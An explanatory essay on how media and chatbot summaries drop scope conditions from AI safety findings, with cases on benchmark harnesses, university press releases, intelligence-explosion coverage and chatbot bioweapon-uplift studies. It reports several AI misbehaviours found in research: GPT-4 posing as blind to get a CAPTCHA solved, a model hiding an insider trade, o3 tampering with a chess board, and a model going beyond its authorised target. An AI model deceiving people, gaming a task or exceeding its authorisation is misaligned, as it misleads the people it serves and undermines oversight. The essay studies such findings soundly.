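# Whether media summaries make compatible AI safety findings look like disagreement

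## When two findings contradict each other and when they only seem to

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Much of it is experimental. Researchers give a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) a task or a staged situation, usually many times, and record what it produces. Some studies measure capability, or whether a model can do a dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network. Others measure propensity, which Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, define as the tendency to attempt an act, whether or not the system can carry it out. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with the tools they had before. Surveys collect AI researchers' forecasts, including their estimates of existential risk, which is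 the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

Few members of the public read AI safety papers. They read short reports of them, and two reports can seem to contradict each other even when the researchers behind both are right. Whether this has anything to do with public doubt about AI risk depends first on what counts as a contradiction.

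### The route from paper to reader

A finding normally starts in a paper or technical report that describes the methods, then passes through a series of writers who each have less room than the one before. The laboratory or university announces it in a post or press release. A reporter writes a news story from the paper, the announcement, or both. An editor adds a headline, and someone puts the headline or the story's most striking number on social media. Later, a chatbot may compress any of these into a sentence or two for a user who asks.

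Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. Much of this research appeared as blog posts or social media threads, and as far as they could tell in July 2025, none of the main articles they reviewed had passed formal peer review. They also retell a well-known story from OpenAI's technical documentation for GPT-4. The model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and posed as a blind person so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, or that a researcher did the web browsing because the model could not.

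### How to write a finding out in full

A full statement of a finding specifies the model, the setting, the people involved, the comparison, the measure, and the result.

The model entry gives the exact version and whether its safeguards were on. The setting entry includes the instructions, the tools and any help from the researchers, so the missing TaskRabbit details belong there. The people entry lists any participants. The comparison might be an older model, or volunteers with only a search engine. The measure is whatever the researchers counted. All the entries except the result are the finding's scope conditions, the circumstances in which the researchers showed that it holds.

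Two findings are compatible if both can be true when each is stated with its conditions. Otherwise they contradict each other, which happens only when their results differ and the other five entries match, and at least one finding is wrong. If the results differ and another entry does too, both findings may be right, but they will seem to contradict each other to a reader who sees only the results.

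Health communication researchers make much the same distinction. Carpenter, Geryk and colleagues (2015), in *Conflicting health information*, define conflicting information as two or more propositions that are logically inconsistent, so that a person could not believe both. By this definition, "coffee is bad for your heart" conflicts with "coffee is not bad for your heart" but not with "coffee prevents type 2 diabetes", although someone deciding whether to drink coffee may feel torn by the claims about heart disease and diabetes. Their example of a heart drug is closest to the AI cases. One news story reports that the drug prevents heart attacks and another that it has no effect on deaths from cardiovascular disease. Readers see a dispute, but the stories report different measures.

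The same problem arises in a simpler form when biologists merge databases. *Context-based resolution of semantic conflicts in biological pathways* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2015) treated "A increases B" and "A decreases B" as a conflict when both appeared in the same pathway, and added terms for tissue and environment to resolve such conflicts. Both entries can stay if, as in an example from *Literature mining for context-specific molecular relations using multimodal representations (COMMODAR)*, one protein raises another's activity in healthy people and lowers it in melanoma patients.

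Two entries can match without being identical, because a broad entry includes narrower ones. The claim that no AI model ever deceives a user in effect has "any" as its entry for model and setting, so a single deceptive model refutes it. Generic statements such as "AI models deceive users" cause trouble partly because they specify no number, model or condition, so a reader cannot tell how much they cover. Two runs of the same test seldom give identical numbers, so two results contradict each other only if they differ by more than the usual variation between runs.

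The form can also be misused. No two studies match in every detail, so someone could argue that any two findings are compatible by pointing to a later date or a slightly different prompt. Such a difference means only that both findings may be true. To learn whether it caused the results to differ, researchers have to change that one entry and keep the others the same.

Published reports often leave out the details needed to tell whether two findings contradict each other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, requires developers to state which versions of a model they tested, whether any was identical to the released version, and which safeguards were in place. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that they gave many recommended details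 inconsistently and a few not at all. The gaps are wider across AI testing in general. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test. They could compare scores from different organisations in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of the 94 differences may be noise, because the threshold makes no allowance for chance, and others may come from errors or different test settings. Outsiders often can't tell which explanation applies because the details are missing.

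### One model, two true scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, one of the foundation's reasoning tests for AI. The test puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It measures capability and has no direct bearing on safety, but the two scores are a clear example because one organisation reported both and listed the conditions.

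What differed most was the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains from one request to the next. Written out from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two findings look like this:

| Entry | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort |
| Setting | Standard harness: the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep | Provider Adapter harness: hidden reasoning carries over between requests, and software condenses long conversations |
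| People | None in the run itself | None in the run itself |
| Comparison | Human players, who can solve every game | Human players, who can solve every game |
| Measure | Score on the Semi-Private set of games | Score on the Semi-Private set of games |
| Result | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both figures are true, and they do not contradict each other. They come from runs that differ in both the harness and the reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it acts). ARC Prize ran every effort level under both harnesses, so we can compare the harnesses at the same effort level. The scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort. The harness therefore accounts for the gap, and the difference in effort hardly affects the conclusion.

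The same runs contain a second apparent contradiction, which nobody seems to have argued about. Under the standard harness, Astra's score on this test rises from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, although, oddly, it is 35.2% with no reasoning effort at all. Under the Provider Adapter, the scores at all six effort levels lie between 96.7% and 99.9%. A summary covering only one harness could therefore fairly say either that effort matters enormously or that it barely matters.

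Reports of the scores outside ARC Prize's page did not always state the test conditions alongside them. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in its main text that Astra saturates the test at 99.9% and mentions the harness only in a footnote. Its results table puts that figure beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, traced Sol's 7.8% to the standard harness and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the pairing without the caveat. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. Sol would also have scored higher under the other conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retaining Sol's reasoning and switching on the condensing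 of long conversations.

Other writers kept the condition. Buntz's (2026) headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives both results and the reason for the gap. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the 99.9% on his blog and included the harness and the lower score in the same sentence. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* has perhaps the plainest explanation for a general reader: the model was the same in both runs, and only how much of its own thinking it could retain changed.

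The episode had one real mismatch, and it was small. TNW noticed that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had given the standard-harness score as 66% in a social media post, while the score in the foundation's table was 62.7%. If he meant the same run, the two reports differ only in the result, and one of the numbers is wrong. TNW used the figure from the table.

### Existence claims, rate claims and null results

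Findings also differ in the kind of result they report, and people who compare them often overlook this.

An existence claim is a claim that something can happen at least once under some conditions. For example, a model in a simulated trading job acted on an insider tip and then hid from its manager that it had done so. Summerfield and colleagues quote the experimenters, who called their single example "an existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

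A rate claim is about how often something happens in a stated set of cases. For example, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues report 8% on the same measure for another model, DeepSeek R1, so a headline about "AI" cheating at chess would hide a ninefold difference. Safeguards can affect the rate as much as the model does. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one security test and Astra in none, and that Sol ran without its normal safeguards.

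A null result means that a study detected no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. In an invented example, 23 of 50 volunteers succeed at a task with a chatbot and 20 of 50 succeed without one. The gap is 6 percentage points, but with groups this small the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 13 points worse to about 25 points better. It would be correct to report that the study found no clear difference, but not that chatbots do not help. A second study that found a gain of 15 points would be compatible with the first.

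An existence claim, such as "a model has done this", is very hard to contradict because it is consistent with any rate above zero. It is even consistent with a test in which the behaviour never appears. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that 100 runs will include no misbehaviour. The claim can therefore be true alongside "models almost never do this", and both are often true in safety research.

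The more common mistake is to read a claim that a behaviour exists as a claim about how often it happens. Summerfield and colleagues object that striking single examples are quoted as firmer evidence than their discoverers intended, and they want each example reported with how often it occurred. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, similarly recommends that researchers separate capability from propensity more clearly and gather more evidence of propensity. That is fair, but showing that a behaviour exists can matter even when the behaviour is rare. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 uses would appear about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily uses.

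### The hypothesis in five steps

The idea that compatible findings feed public doubt is really a chain of five claims, and any of them could be false.

1. Writers who summarise a finding drop its scope conditions. Buntz's headline is a small counterexample.
2. The shortened versions conflict. They need not, since two reports can both lose their conditions and still point the same way.
3. The same readers meet both versions. Many people follow only one or two outlets, or read very little about AI.
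4. Those readers infer that experts disagree or do not know. They might instead believe the source they already trusted, blame the journalists, or fail to notice the conflict.
5. That inference lowers their concern about AI risk. It could also leave their concern where it was, or raise it.

Health research makes the later steps somewhat plausible. Carpenter and colleagues note that laypeople may take conflict among experts for bias or incompetence, and *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper, reports that conflicting messages about vaccines lower public trust. But Carpenter and colleagues also cite evidence that conflicting information can increase people's sense of risk, which is the reverse of the fifth step.

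The hypothesis requires all five steps to hold, so it can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each step had a 60% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 8% of the time. The 60% is made up, but the calculation shows why even very good evidence for one step, such as evidence that summaries drop conditions, does little to support the hypothesis by itself.

Public doubt about AI risk can mean disbelieving that AI could cause a catastrophe, giving low priority to preventing one, or distrusting the people who warn of it. Someone who decides the experts are only squabbling may trust them less but fear the technology more.

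## How press releases, headlines and chatbots drop a finding's conditions

Any one-sentence summary of a research paper leaves out detail, which is a problem only when the claim in the summary is stronger than the claim in the paper. Most edits that strengthen a claim this way change only a word or two.

### Small edits that widen a claim

The simplest edit deletes a condition. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared chatbots' summaries of research with the originals. One original reported a trial in which the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the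 26 weeks. If a second, two-year trial found no benefit, it would contradict the summary but not the first trial.

Another edit replaces "can" or "might" with a plain verb. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" becomes "drinking wine increases cancer risk". In AI safety, the same edit makes a claim that something can happen sound like a claim that it usually does: "a model in a simulated trading job can hide an insider trade" becomes "AI models hide insider trades". Keeping "can" may not be enough. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, put "can cause" and "causes" in the same category because earlier research suggested that readers do. They counted a claim as cautious only if it used words such as "may", "might", "could" or "linked". Safety researchers often use "can" to mean that something has happened at least once, so readers may take their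 claims as stronger than intended.

A rate can also turn into a generic statement, as when "o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games" becomes "AI models cheat at chess". Peters and Chin-Yee found that the older chatbots they tested most often widened a result by replacing a quantified claim with a generic one. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two chatbots differ in how much they take a generic to cover, so a scientist may write one in good faith and still lead readers to overgeneralise.

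Summaries can also subtly change null results. The researchers in one coffee trial reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" these extra heartbeats. Changing the past tense to the present turns a result about the people in the trial into a general claim about coffee. "Significantly" here means by more than chance would easily explain. An editor who takes it to mean "by much" will cut it, and the story will be that coffee has no effect on the heartbeat.

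The hardest edit to spot keeps every number but renames what the researchers measured. For example, "the model's accuracy collapsed on complex tasks" becomes "the model cannot think". In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) cites a paper that made a similar argument, and points out that human brains also have limits on how complex a task they can handle, yet people still count as thinking. Wilson advises language researchers who talk to reporters to explain what a word such as "reason" means in context and to describe the test behind it. Otherwise, if one team reports that a model passed a mathematics exam and another reports that it failed a set of puzzles, readers may be told both that AI can reason and that it can't, even though the two results are compatible.

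### Press releases and the news that follows them

Reporters get much of the blame for overstated science news, and *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined how much of it they deserve. The team collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They looked for three ways of going beyond the paper: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal language about a study that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

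| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By a rough calculation from Sumner and colleagues' counts, about 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. This is a correlation, as they acknowledge. A press officer and a reporter might independently exaggerate a paper in the same way if its findings are easy to overstate. But reporters rely heavily on press releases, so copying is the more likely explanation for most of the overlap. Press officers usually draft releases with the scientists, who approve the text, so Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists. Their method compares releases and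 stories with the paper, so it misses any overstatement already in the paper.

Sumner and colleagues found no clear evidence that exaggeration attracts more coverage. At least one news story followed 59% of the press releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without, and the gap was also about 7 percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. For advice, the margin of error ran from 6 points lower with exaggeration to 21 points higher, so exaggeration may well increase coverage. A summary could easily misreport the result as showing that it doesn't.

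*Causal interpretation of correlational studies* examined medical news on the website of the official journal for German physicians. Among headlines with a matching press release, 78 stated flatly that one thing causes another, but only 32 of the 78 releases did the same. Of the other 46 releases, 18 reported an association, 14 used "could", 3 used "can" and 11 were neutral. The headline went further than the release in more than half of these cases, so on these counts alone the newsroom seems to be at fault.

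This is compatible with the British result because the two analyses used different measures. Sumner and colleagues judged the headline together with the first two sentences of each story and counted only claims that went beyond the paper. The German analysis compared the headline alone with the whole release. Some of the studies were randomised trials, so a blunt headline is sometimes justified. Press releases may introduce most of the exaggeration in the opening of a story, and editors may then add more in the headline.

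Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices to find out whether better press releases would produce better news. They randomly assigned 312 health press releases to four groups before publication. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with "may" or "is linked to" for correlations and direct causal verbs for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. For the third, they made both suggestions, and for the fourth, they suggested only replacing a word with a synonym, which was irrelevant to the claims. The researchers then read the resulting news without knowing which group it came from.

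The differences between the groups were small. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the team had set out to correct the release's claims and 52% when it had not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories against 10%, a difference that could be chance. But press offices were free to refuse suggestions and turned down about four in ten, and many releases that received no suggestion were already careful. When Adams and colleagues sorted the stories by what the published release contained, the gaps were wider, at 60% against 32% for headlines and 20% against none for statements about cause. That comparison was not randomised, so something else about the careful releases might explain the wider gaps. Even in that comparison, four out of five stories left out the statement about cause that was in the release.

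In the trial, 55% of press releases led to news coverage whether or not the team had tried to correct their claims, which gives press officers little reason to fear that caution will reduce coverage. Press offices may already have been changing. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported a fall in overstated causal claims after the 2014 study, though the timing alone can't show that the study caused it.

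All of this evidence comes from health research, and summaries of AI safety findings may drop conditions more or less often. AI companies write their own announcements and have products to sell. When safety research first appears as a blog post, there may be no earlier, more careful text to check it against.

### Chatbot summaries, and the papers themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot about a paper can learn about it without a press release or news story. Peters and Chin-Yee tested how well chatbot summaries preserve a finding's conditions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and checked whether each summary replaced a quantified statement with a generic one, the past tense with the present, or a description with a recommendation.

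Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one of these broad forms. The table shows how many summaries did, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

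Asking for accuracy made three of these four models overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why, but they suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant more when they try not to. Most of the newer models also overgeneralised more than the older ones, perhaps because people who rate chatbot answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but few ordinary users can adjust it.

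Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some chatbots' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the chatbots' summaries. The experts are a high standard, because doctors writing for doctors have less reason to oversell than a university press office does, so a chatbot might be no worse than a typical press release.

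The test behind these figures counts a change of tense as overgeneralisation, so a summary can fail it without misleading anyone. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current chatbots overgeneralise.

Peters and Chin-Yee's paper on overgeneralisation is careful, but its discussion also comes close to treating a lack of significant difference as a lack of effect. They write that the tendency to overgeneralise "was not observed" in Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave broad conclusions in 40 summaries, twice as many as in the abstracts themselves. ChatGPT-4.5 gave them in 41 and was listed among the models that overgeneralise, because its result fell just on the other side of the usual statistical threshold.

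Some caution may disappear before anyone summarises a paper. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers for testing summaries, reports that hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in abstracts after chatbots came into wide use. The rate of confident words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed. The researchers think chatbot-assisted writing may be responsible, which fits the timing, but other habits in the field could have changed as well.

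### One paper, two universities

In August 2024, a team led by Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath presented a paper on "emergent abilities", skills that language models appear to develop without explicit training. The team concluded that memory, fluency in language and in-context learning, in which a model works from instructions or examples in the user's request, could together explain these abilities. Each university announced the work separately.

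The University of Bath (2024) opened its announcement by claiming that ChatGPT and similar models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". TU Darmstadt, Gurevych's university, headlined its short notice *LLMs* (2024) with the claim that independent, complex thinking is "not (yet) possible after all".

Several of the edits described above distinguish Bath's announcement from Darmstadt's. Darmstadt reported that there was no evidence of models developing complex thinking. Bath wrote that they "have no potential" to master new skills without explicit instruction, which turns a lack of evidence into a claim of impossibility. Darmstadt's "(yet)" allowed that this could change, while Bath forecast that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Bath also presented a test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks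 as a finding about whether they threaten human survival. This assumes that a language model could endanger humanity only through skills that nobody had trained or instructed it to use, and the announcement offers no evidence for that assumption.

Both universities quoted Gurevych's warning that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The Darmstadt notice puts it at the start of the second paragraph, after about 120 words, while the Bath announcement puts it in the last of fifteen paragraphs, after more than 500. Darmstadt's version also begins with "However", which marks the warning as a limit on the finding, but Bath replaced that word with an ellipsis.

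*UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* reports from interviews that press officers care that a caveat is present, but not necessarily where it appears. Journalists, however, have often remarked that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. Anyone who stops after the first few paragraphs of Bath's press release will miss Gurevych's warning.

The danger Gurevych mentions is fake news, and Bath's announcement also accepts that people can misuse the technology. On this point the universities' statements are compatible, because AI can be a threat without being an existential one. A reader who saw one university's headline claim and the other's quotation could still easily think they disagreed. The universities did differ in how far they extrapolated from the same experiments.

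Tayyar Madabushi helped Bath's press office stretch the findings. In the announcement, he calls the fear of a model doing something unexpected and dangerous "not valid". In a university blog post, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, he makes the broad claim in the title and repeats it in the conclusion, conceding only that some completely different technology might pose such a risk one day. As Sumner and colleagues would lead us to expect, the exaggeration was present before any reporter saw the paper. Tayyar Madabushi may believe the stronger claim, and researchers are entitled to opinions that go beyond their data, but in an announcement such an opinion looks like the result.

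The forecast about complex reasoning is out of date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

### A warning about something "far from certain"

That paper was published on 28 September 2026 and itself became news. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, compressing years of progress into months or less. They think this could happen, that it could bring great benefits and extreme risks, and that governments should prepare now. They also write that "much uncertainty" remains.

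Most headlines led with the alarm. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote for the news site Axios that AI pioneers "warn of an 'intelligence explosion'", and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, used nearly the same words for TNW. The Korean headline by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, paired the explosion with a "threat to humanity". In *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026), Romania's HotNews.ro reported that the "godfathers of AI" were worried that the technology "will" undergo a dangerous explosion, though worrying that something will happen is not quite the same as predicting it.

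The body of a report usually kept more of the caution, but not all of it. The table compares the paper with three shorter accounts, one of them a web summary by GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works: GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

| In the paper | In a shorter account |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research "could" trigger an intelligence explosion | Olson: AI models that automate their own improvement "will create" one |
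| "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 | 정: the researchers think that AI could automate most such projects within two years |
| The evidence is "preliminary and sometimes mixed" | GovAI: the evidence is "preliminary" |
| A year's progress could take about five weeks, under several conditions | Olson: "in one scenario", a year's advances could take weeks |

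The five-week figure depends on more conditions than a news story can usually include. One is the value of *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast AI adds research labour with how fast new advances get harder to find. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited data. If AI had taken over all AI research, *r* stayed in that range, and nothing else held progress back, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

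Other limits might well hold it back. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether computing power would be a bottleneck mixed. A single large training run can take three months or more. Some tasks may resist automation, and data may run short in fields such as biology, where feedback from the physical world is slow.

Olson's "in one scenario" is a decent substitute for those conditions, but "will create" is not. It makes a flat prediction that conflicts with a later part of the same short article, labeled "Reality check", where Olson reports that the authors consider an intelligence explosion "far from certain". Changing "will" back to "could" would remove the conflict.

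The remaining message is a warning about an uncertain event, which is not a contradiction. "Warn" refers to how bad the event would be and what to do about it, while "far from certain" refers to how likely it is. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Still, a reader who has seen only "AI pioneers warn" and then hears that the pioneers aren't sure could reasonably suspect that somebody has backed down. Nobody has, since the paper's abstract includes both the urgency and the doubt.

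The abstract also makes a slightly stronger claim than the body of the paper. It describes AI systems as "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". In the body, Chan and colleagues write that we should expect "much more substantial automation" in that time and take full automation seriously as a possibility. A reporter who read only the abstract would have come away with the stronger claim.

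Some later coverage was more cautious than GovAI's summary, which mentions the obstacles to an intelligence explosion only as things the feedback loop could overcome. Olson listed them as reasons an explosion might never happen. A week later, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) repeated those reasons in Greek, credited them to Axios, and put the word "possible" in the headline.

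## Biological weapons: reports that chatbots help and reports that they do not

Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) described a study by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Three months later, RAND published the project's final results, which reported that existing chatbots "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. In December 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Someone who saw only the two titles and the quotation could conclude that RAND had reversed its position twice.

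The studies behind such headlines tested different people on different tasks. In RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams write attack plans. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) scored individuals' written answers, and The Independent covered it in *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon*. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had beginners work in a real laboratory. In the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a model answers questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting without a human user. Developers quote its score in their reports on new models, such as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

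| Study | People | Task | Model | Comparison | Result | Headline or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's interim report, October 2023 | Experts | Get chatbots to discuss planning an attack | Chatbots of 2023 | None yet | Some worrying text | Dark Reading: "Chatbot Offers Roadmap" |
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Write an attack plan | Two chatbots, summer 2023 | Internet only | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale, not significant | RAND: "did not measurably change the risk" |
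| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biology experts, 50 students | Answer research questions | GPT-4 | Internet only | 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 points (students) higher out of 10, not significant | The Independent: "probably won't happen" |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | None | Answer expert-written questions | Models from 2025 on | Human experts | Leading models beat experts on tests of this kind | *Beam Model Technical Report*: a test of knowledge |
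| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Leading chatbots, mid-2025 | Internet only | 5.2% succeeded against 6.6%, not significant | Abstract: "a modest performance benefit" |

### RAND's two reports

Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces RAND's own summary of the interim report. The summary calls the findings preliminary. It claims only that AI "can generate concerning text" and leaves the effect on a real operation to future research. Dark Reading's story went much further, reporting that chatbots could give accurate, in-depth instructions for mass destruction once users had broken their safeguards.

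The final report added the internet-only comparison that the interim report lacked. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Eight experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a plan that is weak on either measure. A plan that scores 9 and 1 gets a 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

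Plans from the chatbot teams averaged 3.30 and those from the internet-only teams 3.52. With only 12 teams, the uncertainty is large. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a chatbot. Even a 0.8-point gain would raise the average only to about 4.3, well short of 7, the lowest score that counts as satisfactory. The study is therefore evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not turn poor plans into good ones, at least for teams like these.

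The RAND study is weaker evidence on whether the chatbots helped a little. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. A team's makeup seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last among all 15, but RAND had no similar team without a chatbot to compare them with. A third extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, had the best score, mostly by reading academic papers. Its plan skipped a review stage that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

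Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have produced a null result even if chatbots were dangerous, because the red teams may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers or the study design may have held their plans back. They nevertheless conclude, more firmly, that planning a biological attack is beyond what existing chatbots could assist with. RAND's abstract then moves from the quality of plans to the risk of an attack, which the study did not measure.

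The two reports are nonetheless compatible. The chatbots in the final study also produced worrying text, but it generally matched what was already on the internet. A chatbot can therefore give dangerous information while adding nothing measurable to what a search engine provides. DailyAI's coverage of the final results also included Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap that the 2023 models had not.

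### OpenAI's trial and the missing contradiction

Within a week of RAND's final results, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI had randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to work with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The participants answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

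Neither group's gain in accuracy was statistically significant under the threshold OpenAI used. OpenAI had tested several measures on several tasks, and it set a stricter threshold because making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. It notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, which would have needed no correction. The same data could therefore have supported the headline "GPT-4 significantly improves accuracy on bioweapons questions".

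OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Significance thresholds guard against false alarms, but in a test for danger, missing a real risk may be much worse. That is a good reason to report the size of an effect and its uncertainty, but an unclear gain is still unproven.

The trial also cannot show whether experts benefit more from AI than students do, although the experts' larger gain is easy to misread that way. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The difference in gains could therefore come from expertise, safeguards or both.

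OpenAI contrasted its result with that of RAND, which it said had concluded that chatbots do not increase access to information. It suggested several reasons for the difference, including its unrestricted model, its larger sample, and its use of individuals on short tasks where RAND had used teams over weeks. Any of these might matter, but there may be no difference to explain, because both studies were too small to detect a modest benefit and both sets of results are consistent with one. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sensibly recommended treating neither as conclusive and using both to design better research.

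The news stories diverged more than the studies did, and a reader could easily have thought that two stories about the same OpenAI trial were about different trials. The Independent's full headline ended with the claim that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen". But OpenAI had written that future systems might offer sizable benefits to malicious actors, and the article itself reported that the finding was inconclusive. The Decoder, a technology news site, opened its story with the possibility that language models could speed up the development of bioweapons or make them available to more people, then quoted the "mild uplift" accurately.

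### Eight weeks in a laboratory

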